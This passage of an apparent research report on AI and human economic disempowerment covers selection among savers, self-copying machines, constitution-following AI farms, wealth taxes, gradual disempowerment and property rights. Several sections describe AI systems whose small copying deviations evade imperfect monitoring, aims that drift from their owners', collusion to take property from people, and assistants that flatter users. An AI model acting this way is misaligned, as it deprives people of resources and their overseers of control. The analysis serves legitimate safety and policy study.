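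Suppose the rival has 1 per cent of all resources and invests all of it in power stations and chips. People could divide their 99 per cent equally among 99 groups that invest in the same way. Each group should then end up with about as much as the rival, so people as a whole should keep about 99 per cent. They can do this before they know what they ultimately want, since power stations and chips are useful for almost anything.

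Christiano lists exceptions to his argument. One is that people may fail to build aligned AI, in which case the rival has better advice than they do. Another is that a rival could threaten to kill people, for example with an engineered disease, and people might have no equivalent threat. The copying could also fail if a persuasive system talked people out of their aims, or if people got worse investments than a developer that used its best model for a year before selling it.

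Even when copying works, people can keep up with a rival that consumes nothing only by consuming nothing, or very little, themselves. The assumption is that they could keep their share, but that doesn't imply they would want to.

### Selection for saving

Evolution gave people the drives that helped their ancestors survive, and those drives now determine what a world economy of about a hundred trillion dollars produces. Patel expects a similar selection among future owners, whether they are people, firms or AI systems. Those that grow fastest will come to own the most, so the economy will increasingly make what they want. An owner who spends a lot on human services is unlikely to be among the fastest growing.

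Suppose one owner has 1 per cent of all wealth, earns a return of 10 per cent a year and reinvests all of it. Everyone else also earns 10 per cent but spends half of that return, so their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year.

| Year | Patient owner's share of wealth | Everyone else's wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 9% | 11 |
| 99 | 50% | 125 |
| 198 | 99% | 15,700 |

If the patient owner's wealth grew by 40 per cent a year and everyone else's by 20, the two would be equal after about 30 years. At 10 and 9 per cent, it would take about 500 years. Whether the selection argument matters within a human lifetime therefore depends on how fast the economy grows and how much the owners differ.

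Nobody in the table gets poorer, and by the time the other owners' share has fallen to 1 per cent, they are thousands of times as rich as when they started. This is relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Their shrinking share could also hurt them in absolute terms through the competition for land and energy described earlier.

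Trammell argues that owners who never run out of uses for capital have a reason to save more than others. Someone who wants to explore the universe is an example. If rational, that person saves more and eventually has most of the wealth. The capital share of the whole economy then approaches the capital share of that person's spending, which is close to 100 per cent. Preferring a human therapist to an AI, or being happy with either, does not by itself give anyone a reason to save more.

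If this is right, surveys of what most people want could be a poor guide to long-run spending. Demand for nurses, teachers and singers could stay strong among nearly everyone and still become a negligible share of total spending.

### Would the savers ever stop?

Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. On Patel's podcast he argued that people accumulate it largely to win admiration from their peers, and that once they have enough comfort, they start spending on status, as the great industrialists did when they built libraries. He agreed that the selection argument would be right about a person who simply wanted to accumulate, but said preferences don't usually work that way.

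This describes the typical rich person well, but a handful of exceptions is enough for selection to work if they save for long enough. Imas answered, "I have nothing to say about that," when Patel and Trammell raised this point.

His point about death is stronger. Trammell agrees that people who never tire of accumulating wealth have always existed, and that they failed to take over the economy because their children squandered the money or they left it to foundations that spent it. In the example above, the patient owner's wealth roughly quadruples relative to everyone else's every 30 years. If each generation of heirs lost three quarters of the family fortune, the family's share would stay at about 1 per cent.

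Patel notes that a small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value today, so even thrifty heirs fell behind if they happened to own the wrong companies. Index funds, which buy a slice of every large listed company, made it much easier to keep pace.

All of these protections look fragile. An AI system has no natural lifespan, people may come to live much longer, and a trust managed by an AI system would never have to pass to a careless heir. The historical record shows that fortunes disperse when mortal people own and run them, but it provides little evidence about fortunes held by AI systems or by people with much longer lives.

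Imas also argued that if people have all the machines they want, another machine earns little, so the rich have less reason to invest and more reason to consume. Patel asked how returns could be low in an economy that was growing explosively. Trammell answered that prices can fall as fast as quantities rise. Suppose one robot can build enough robots to leave its owner with 100 next year, but each is then worth a hundredth as many concert tickets. The owner can buy no more tickets than before.

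Falling returns would persuade an owner who wanted concert tickets to stop waiting and buy them. They would not affect an owner who wanted robots, say to settle another solar system, because 100 robots would be just as useful for that purpose as before. Falling returns therefore discourage the savers who meant to spend the money one day, while the others keep saving.

Imas suggested that biological evolution could push the other way. People who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children, so the preference for humans might grow stronger. That may well happen among people, but the selection in the table acts on wealth, not on the number of people, and a childless owner who lives for centuries can end up with more wealth than a family with many descendants.

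### When AI systems copy themselves

This kind of selection does not require anyone to want anything. Dan Hendrycks made the general case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which applies Darwin's logic to any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successfully they spread. *The Selfish Machine* replies that people do most of the selecting of AI, and that they have foresight and can choose traits such as docility, so even a fiercely competitive market might not favour selfish systems. The paper agrees, however, that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

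*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy that falls between these two cases. People own the firms, buy the machines and decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any of them. The software in each machine decides only how to divide the machine's output between new machines and consumer goods. It copies itself onto every machine it makes, and people cannot rewrite it.

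People consume the most when the number of machines is moderate. If the machines multiply far enough, replacing the ones that wear out uses up all the output. The same is true on Korinek's absorption frontier, with land as the scarce resource instead of electricity.

Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement for itself. If buyers can read its software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for such machines. Firms then have no reason to give them much electricity, and the error dies out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and spread, and the only stable outcome is one where people consume nothing.

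In the case in between, buyers see how many copies a machine has made, but with some error. Ely and Szentes prove that, surprisingly, the outcome with no consumption is still the only stable one, however small the error. Suppose buyers can count a machine's copies to within 10 per cent, with big errors rarer than small ones, and they scrap the copies of any machine whose count is higher than error alone could explain. Under one simple distribution of errors, a machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies is caught about 12 per cent of the time, and its line dies out, but a machine that makes 1 per cent too many is caught only 0.5 per cent of the time, so its line grows.

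This result describes where the economy can settle, but not how long it takes to get there. In the example, the small cheat gains about half a per cent per generation. It would need about 2,800 generations to grow from one machine in a million to half of them, which is a very long time for factories but under eight years for software that copies itself daily. If counting in the market were ten times as precise, the most successful cheats would spread about 100 times more slowly. Better monitoring could therefore delay their spread a great deal, though it would never make the economy stable.

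The proof also requires errors to become gradually less likely as they get larger, with no sudden cutoff. Suppose instead that all errors up to 10 per cent were equally likely and larger ones never happened. The machine with 1 per cent too many copies would then get caught 5 per cent of the time, and its line would shrink. Such errors seem less realistic, but the example shows how much the result depends on catching very small deviations.

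In this model, foresight protects people only from traits they can observe. Firms would select docile machines, as *The Selfish Machine* predicts, if they could tell which ones were docile. Market prices do not protect people from hidden traits either. Pinter found that prices restrain agents whose aims stay fixed, but here selection changes the aims.

### Could AI systems keep one another honest?

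In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes humans have no control and asks whether AI systems could still keep one another generous towards people. His agents run farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and a farm has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. It then sends some of the beer to people and invests the rest in expansion, so a generous farm expands more slowly than a selfish one that trades as much.

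He ran this economy with 100 farms, using an OpenAI language model, GPT-6 Luna, to make every decision. Each farm follows a short written constitution. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms die, and farms that invested more are more likely to win the vacant places, where they install their own constitution. The farms also revise their constitutions every round, and some rules get rewritten from scratch. Chassang tried four starting constitutions:

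- Altruists send at least half their beer to people and trade with anybody.
- Enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that won't commit to sending people at least 40 per cent.
- Norm enforcers also refuse farms that are not equally choosy about their own partners.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers relax these rules when generosity in the population is low.

| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer sent to people | Share sent to people |
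|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Plain altruism fails quickly because selfish farms trade freely and outgrow the altruistic ones. Boycotts help, but they also waste barley and hops. People got a larger share of the beer from norm enforcers than from ordinary enforcers, but hardly any more beer. With ten runs of each kind, even the advantage of the pragmatic farms is only moderately certain.

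None of the constitutions stopped the decline. With the first three, the share sent to people averaged about 6 per cent over the last 20 rounds. The farms' generous rules grew weaker and more conditional, or were replaced by useful notes about seeds, but the farms rarely became openly selfish. Chassang set high rates of death and rewriting to reduce computing costs, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about real systems.

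Strict enforcers lose in his mathematical model, where they send people half their beer and each type of farm trades only with its own kind. When selfish farms are rare, they find few partners and die out. But they expand twice as fast from each trade, so they take over once they exceed a third of the population, while enforcers need two thirds. If random changes keep pushing the population back and forth, selfish farms dominate nearly all the time.

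Pragmatic enforcers avoid this by sharing and boycotting only when they are a large majority. When they are few, they behave like selfish farms and so are at no competitive disadvantage. In the version with two types of farm, the population then spends at least half its time in the generous state, under certain conditions on the thresholds. This is strategy stealing, and it has the same drawback as before, because people receive nothing from these farms until the majority returns. Chassang also notes that the calculation is optimistic because it treats a lapse and a recovery as equally likely, when there are many more ways to weaken a rule than to restore it.

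The scheme works only if farms can read each other's constitutions before they trade. Real AI companies can publish a constitution, but an outsider can't easily check that a system follows it in every decision. The scheme also needs many separate producers that depend on one another, because a company that grew its own barley and hops could ignore any boycott.

Both models point to the same weakness in Christiano's argument. An owner's share lasts only if the owner's aims pass unchanged from one generation of machines to the next. If copying introduces even small errors and selection favours some of them, the owner may keep legal title while the machines gradually come to serve other aims.

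### Which taxes and ownership rules would stop the drift?

An equal tax on all wealth would not stop the patient owner in the earlier example from gaining a large share, because it slows the patient owner and everyone else by the same proportion. With a tax of 2 per cent a year, the patient owner still has half of all wealth by year 99 if the government gives the revenue to people who spend it. A tax on consumption would do even less, since the patient owner consumes nothing.

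The patient owner's share levels off instead if everyone else receives the tax revenue as capital and keeps it invested like the rest of their wealth. This holds as long as the tax doesn't change what anyone earns or saves.

| Yearly tax on all wealth | Patient owner's eventual share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.5% | 89% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 2% | 56% |
| 4% | 12% |
| 5% | 0% |

Patel worried that a wealth tax of 0.5 per cent would not stay that low, since income tax also started small and climbed. In this example, a tax that stayed at 0.5 per cent would hardly matter. The rate needed to stop the patient owner from gaining at all rises with growth, and is about 14 per cent a year at growth rates of 40 and 20 per cent.

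Governments could instead tax only the largest fortunes and spare ordinary savers. But an owner could avoid the tax by splitting a fortune among many companies, much as AI managers could get around a limit on the size of A-corps.

Inheritance taxes reduce fortunes, as careless heirs did in the past. In the example, a 75 per cent tax every 30 years would hold the patient owner's share at about 1 per cent. An owner who never dies would never pay an inheritance tax, so the tax would have to fall due on fixed dates. Britain already charges many trusts up to 6 per cent every ten years, but that charge would have to be about 37 per cent to cancel the patient owner's advantage.

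A public fund could keep the citizens' share from shrinking by reinvesting as much as the most patient private owner, but if that owner reinvested everything, the fund would never pay anything out. If the fund paid out just 1 per cent of its wealth each year, after a century it would have shrunk to 37 per cent of its original size relative to that owner's wealth. At an annual return of 10 per cent, it would still be about 5,000 times as large as at the start. Citizens who care mainly about their standard of living might reasonably accept that, while those who want a say in what the economy is for would have more reason to tax the private owner.

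None of these taxes applies to software that spreads without owning anything. The most direct remedy in Ely and Szentes's model would be to stop machines from passing on their own code. If owners had to install an approved version on every new machine, a small copying error would stay in the machine where it occurred, even if nobody could detect it. But the approved version would need updates, and if AI systems wrote the updates, they could pass on their errors through them.

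## Can people keep control of an economy that no longer needs their work?

Taxes, public funds and limits on AI property all depend on governments continuing to serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have done so largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Once machines can do all that, governments may lose interest in the public even if no AI system tries to seize power. Critics reply that people could live safely on what they own, as pensioners do, with AI advisers to look after their interests.

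### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
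3. If AI takes over these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little at a firm with no staff.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI will be better at collecting those rewards.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby against limits on replacing them.
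6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command meaningful resources, and they may be unable even to feed themselves.

Each step comes from an ordinary decision. A firm that makes people check its AI's work loses orders to a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials and officers falls behind one that automates their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough.

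The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Suppose income is 100, wages make up 60 of it, and the government taxes all of it at 30 per cent. A general strike would idle most machines as well as most workers, so the government could lose nearly all of its 30. If wages are 5 and the machines run without people, the government loses only 1.5. Human soldiers matter in a similar way, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their subjects because they needed taxes and military service from them.

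The historical link between work and power is weaker than this argument implies. Slave owners depended on their slaves' labour, but that did not give the slaves a vote. Work gives people power only if they can withhold it, and in democracies many people who do no paid work can vote. The argument is stronger as a claim about how badly a state can treat its people. Even the cruellest regimes have needed some people alive, fed and willing to carry out orders, and those that couldn't manage this eventually collapsed. A fully automated state would not depend on people in this way.

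Culture has had a similar limit. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology even when it had hardly any human followers left.

### How it could look like prosperity

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people at least stay rich, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormous.

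The first can turn into the second without any change in the trend. Suppose people at first receive all income and spend 1 per cent of it on the land and energy they need to live. Their income then grows by 5 per cent a year, while the economy grows by 15 per cent because AI systems keep reinvesting for their own ends. Suppose also that these people own no land or power stations, and that the price of their necessities rises as fast as the economy.

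| Year | Whole economy | People's income | People's share of income | Part of people's income spent on necessities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 20 | 16 | 2.7 | 16% | 6% |
| 40 | 268 | 7 | 2.6% | 38% |
| 50 | 1,084 | 11.5 | 1.1% | 94% |

After 20 years, people have lost control of five sixths of the economy, but they have far more left to spend after paying for necessities than they did before. By year 51, they can no longer afford necessities. If they owned the land and power stations, rising prices would make them richer instead, so the outcome in this example depends on who owns the things that machines can't make more of.

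Household spending and GDP would give little warning during the first few decades. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. Unsupervised spending comes closest to the AI-held share, although an AI system can spend money faithfully without supervision.

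Using one system to repair another can also backfire. If the government replaces lost wages with payments, people get their income back, but they now rely on the government for it, and the government no longer depends on their taxes.

### Would AI income work like oil income?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a closely related danger the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 series of essays with that title. They compare advanced AI to oil. A ruler who can live off oil revenue has little reason to pay for schools or listen to taxpayers, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live off AI to lose interest in ordinary people for the same reason.

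The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. It found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can tax little and spend a lot, which reduces public demand for a say in government. They can afford strong security forces. And their people are slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to encourage political organisation.

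Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century onwards, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, a government's ability to collect oil money without anyone's consent matters more than how much oil the country has.

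Norway is the usual example of a country whose institutions survived an oil boom. It was already a stable democracy when drillers found oil there in 1969. The state puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and under its own guideline it should spend only about 3 per cent of the fund a year. But most Norwegians also work, and the government still taxes their wages. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a large income that needs few workers, but much weaker evidence that they would survive in a country where nobody's work is needed.

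Kuwait comes closer to that situation. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work, while the state provides citizens with jobs, subsidies and health care. Citizens live well, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved their elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. That looks a lot like relative disempowerment. However, the foreigners, whose work the country needs, have even less say than the citizens, so legal status seems to matter at least as much as economic usefulness.

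AI income could be worse than oil income in one respect, because even an oil state needs human police and soldiers, whom AI might replace. It could be better in another, because governments often own the oil but private companies own most AI, so a government would still have to tax somebody. If a few companies paid nearly all the tax, the government would probably listen mainly to them. If ordinary citizens owned the AI systems, the government would have to ask them for revenue, much as it asks workers today.

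That is also roughly why Imas would rather give people capital than send them payments. He told Patel that if people depend on a cheque for basic needs, "it really matters who's in power", and he called the arrangement dangerous. When Patel asked whether every kind of redistribution has this problem, Imas replied that someone who owns shares is just a normal shareholder, with property rights.

Alaskans lost part of a yearly state payment even though they could vote and most had other income, which shows that the worry is realistic. The state has paid residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depended on a yearly budget decision. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but as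 of 2025 the legislature had not returned to the old formula. No government has abolished the dividend, and the case doesn't show how far cuts could go.

Shares would be harder for a government to take away than a payment, because seizing them would frighten other investors. But they are still a legal claim that depends on the government to enforce it, and the government can also tax the dividends.

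### Could people live as retired owners?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks enforceable property rights would be enough. In *Prefer Law to Values* he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell, so she doesn't much care whether the locals share her values. She wants low prices and neighbours who won't rob her. Hanson argues that if the robots respect property, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

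*What the Future Holds*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes Hanson's view that the few humans who aren't robots might keep a high standard of living while most other descendants of humanity live near subsistence. Hanson's position is therefore compatible with extreme relative disempowerment, since he claims only that disempowerment need not become absolute.

Pensioners already own much of the wealth in rich countries while doing little paid work. Younger people could easily overpower them but rarely try to take their wealth. Governments often treat pensioners generously. In almost every year since the early 2010s, Britain has raised its state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent.

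Some people who lived on savings or a pension have been less lucky. In 1923, inflation wiped out the savings of Germans who held government bonds, and Greece cut its pensions repeatedly after its debt crisis of 2010. Pensioners who lose their savings may have nothing else to live on, unlike workers, who can go on earning.

Pensioners also have protections that people might lack in an automated economy. They vote in large numbers, they have working children, and most workers expect to be old one day and want the pension system to last until then. AI systems will never become pensioners, so they would lack that last reason to leave pensions alone.

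The British aristocracy is a longer-lasting example, and the two sides draw opposite lessons from it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the landed families lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the wealth. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, pointed out in a comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off as their class declined, and that most other people gained.

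Both are right about the history. It supports Hanson's narrower claim, because many families stayed rich for generations after they stopped running the country. But the people who took over from them were also human, needed the same courts to protect their own fortunes, and often married into the old families.

### Farmers, nomads and common land

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a short essay replying to Hanson, argues that property rights tend to give way when somebody else could use a resource much more efficiently. Its examples are farming societies, which displaced nomads by force instead of buying their land, and English landowners, who forcibly enclosed fields that villagers had shared.

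Hanson argues that AI systems that robbed people would have to worry about being robbed next. Suppose AI systems own 99 per cent of all wealth and people own 1 per cent. Robbing people would gain the AI systems at most 1 per cent of all wealth, while a breakdown of property law that destroyed a fifth of what they own would cost them about 20 per cent. On average, they would lose by robbing people if it raised the chance of a breakdown by more than about 5 percentage points. On this reasoning, people become safer as their share shrinks, since there is less to steal.

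The essay replies that AI systems may not fear a breakdown. They can share improvements with one another, so they have little to gain from seizing each other's resources. People can't adopt those improvements, so their land stays inefficient while they keep it. AI systems could therefore agree to take from people but not from one another.

English history fits this reply fairly well. Between 1604 and 1914 Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which covered about a fifth of England. Owners with a legal title usually received a plot, while villagers who had grazed a cow on the common only by custom often got little or nothing. Landowners did not go on to seize each other's estates, which the law still protected.

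Holding proper titles may not be enough to protect people if others write the laws. Native Americans held much of their land under treaties, but settlers wrote the laws without them. An 1887 law broke up the shared holdings into private plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. By 1934, Native American land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would be more like people's trading partners than like invading farmers. In a 2026 interview for the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he discusses a future in which AI systems have spent decades being better than people at some things and worse at others. Having had to work with people throughout that time, they have joined the same property system, and robbing people would undermine a system they rely on. Farmers and nomads shared no such system. Like Salib and Goldstein,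 he also expects property to give AI systems something to lose. His essay *The case for AI property rights* adds that even a system that wanted only paperclips could get a job and buy some.

Arbel and colleagues similarly expect that many AI-run companies would act together against one that broke the rules. This would help if one system went rogue, but not if most of the companies supported a new rule that took property only from people.

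AI systems could also buy what they want. If a field is worth far more as a data centre site than as a farm, both sides gain from a sale, and taking the field by force would save the buyer only the purchase price. This is a problem for Korinek's human reservation, because a ban on selling land leaves AI systems with no peaceful way to get land.

The property defence depends most on Hanson's assumption that robots would use the same law with people as among themselves. People can insist on this while they still make the laws. If they lose that power, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, their protection depends on whether AI systems can deny people the law's protection without endangering their own property. The historical cases suggest that a dominant group can often do this to others.

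David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is unsure how this would turn out. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there are many reasons to think people's property might still be respected, and that keeping humans alive would be very cheap. But he finds it frightening to imagine humanity as a "useless head of state" over a machine economy it doesn't understand.

### Would good advice be enough?

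Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks Kulveit and colleagues skip a step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he agrees that people will stop earning wages. But if AI systems earn no wages either, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't force them to give their wealth away, because an owner can let AI systems run her business unsupervised and still keep the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, cheap copying would probably keep those wages low, and governments could tax the rest.

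Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence this way, but he doubts that everyone would. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If AI systems are aligned, these leaders will have truthful AI advisers far smarter than they are. The advisers would warn them well before they lost control, and such a small group should be able to agree on a way to prevent it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all people despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

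He also objects to treating every decision that people hand to AI as a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system could get them more of what they want. In the terms of this report, the owner of the chemicals firm would gain effective control if she replaced her managers with better and more honest ones, even if she understood the business no better.

His objection seems right about the people at the very top. If a few dozen people controlled nearly all the machines, humans would still hold formal and effective control, and the AI-held share could be zero. But nearly everyone else would be as powerless as in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

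Ordinary people could have AI advisers as well. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends this, but a follow-up post by one of its authors, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, explains why it may not be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that individuals now have 60 per cent of the world's influence, and companies and states have 20 per cent each. If everybody gets an AI adviser, companies and states will get them too, and they can afford much more computing power than individuals can.

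Today a company can think only as well as its employees, so a clever customer can sometimes outwit it. A customer using a cheap AI model would have less chance against a company using the most expensive one. A company's AI systems can also work together on a single plan, while millions of personal advisers each serve a different person. The post concludes that personal advisers would help, but people would also need a state that tries to strengthen its citizens.

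To keep control, people must also want to hear the truth. Davidson describes how his own argument could fail in a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt the leaders' models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies sell more of those. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend some resources on their own projects, and treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. A minority still pays for honest advice and invests carefully, but it keeps shrinking. Davidson finds this story more convincing than he had expected, though still less likely than the other dangers.

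In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that, by default, people will voluntarily give AI systems more and more power until the systems control the future, even if the systems do what their users and developers want. Legal rights for AI could speed this up. One critic had listed several assumptions under which people would stay in charge. Replying on the forum LessWrong, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expected the assumption about AI rights to be the most important one and the first to break down.

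The case for advisers therefore depends mainly on people getting advice that is honest, about as good as what companies and governments get, and welcome enough that they act on it. Aligned AI would make honest advice possible, but it would not guarantee the other two conditions.

### Would people notice in time?

Davidson thinks a gradual problem is easier to fix than a sudden one, because people can watch it develop and use powerful AI to help fix it. If AI systems are only slightly misaligned, he expects people to set millions of them to work on the flaw while it is still small. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because the process that creates the problem also takes away the wages, votes and public attention that people would use to correct it.

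The political response to job losses may depend on how quickly they happen. Imas told Patel that a rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points becomes a national emergency if it happens quickly, and governments showed during the Covid pandemic that they can spend money fast in such cases. He worries more about gradual losses. American telephone companies automated their operators' jobs between about 1920 and 1940. The operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay, and there was no single moment that might have forced a political response.

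If this is a guide, people's best chance to secure their position may come during a fast wave of job losses, when they are angry and most of them still have some economic power. If jobs disappeared slowly, people would have more time to act but would feel less pressure to do so.

### Jobs that only people may do

The law could keep people in certain roles even when machines are better at them. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. Imas pointed out that licensing rules also protect lawyers, partly because clients need somebody who can take responsibility when things go wrong. That reason would weaken if an AI-run company could hold assets and clients could sue it.

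Trammell expects all such protections to be "transitional", including the rule that judges, jurors and legislators must be human. He told Patel that people have reorganised politics many times, from small bands of hunters to empires. He thinks political systems run by AI will probably outcompete the alternatives once they are much more efficient.

How quickly that happens depends on how much keeping people in these roles slows growth. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One has AI judges and legislators and grows by 15 per cent a year, while the other reserves these jobs for people. If the second country grows by 14 per cent a year, its economy will be about a third smaller than its rival's after 50 years, which its citizens might accept. If it grows by only 10 per cent, its economy will be about a ninth of the size, and it may be unable to defend itself.

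A country could limit delays by reserving only a few decisions for people. If a human judge had to hear every dispute between AI-run companies, trade would slow to the speed of the courts, but a human vote on the annual budget or on whether to go to war would cause very little delay. Trammell's argument is much weaker for rare decisions like these, unless war or competition leaves no time for people to make them.

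Roles that take few resources to maintain can survive for centuries but may lose importance. England has had juries since the Middle Ages, but they now decide only about 1 per cent of criminal cases in England and Wales. Kulveit and colleagues describe how lawmakers could lose importance too. Politicians would still pass every law, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

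Human legislators who approve laws drafted by AI systems could lose the practical power to reject them, much as the British monarch has. The monarch must still approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708, and a right unused for three centuries would be very hard to use now. The comparison isn't exact, because English kings lost most of their power through a civil war and a revolution. To keep their power, legislators would have to reject some of what their AI systems drafted, and they would need to understand the drafts well enough to know which parts to reject.
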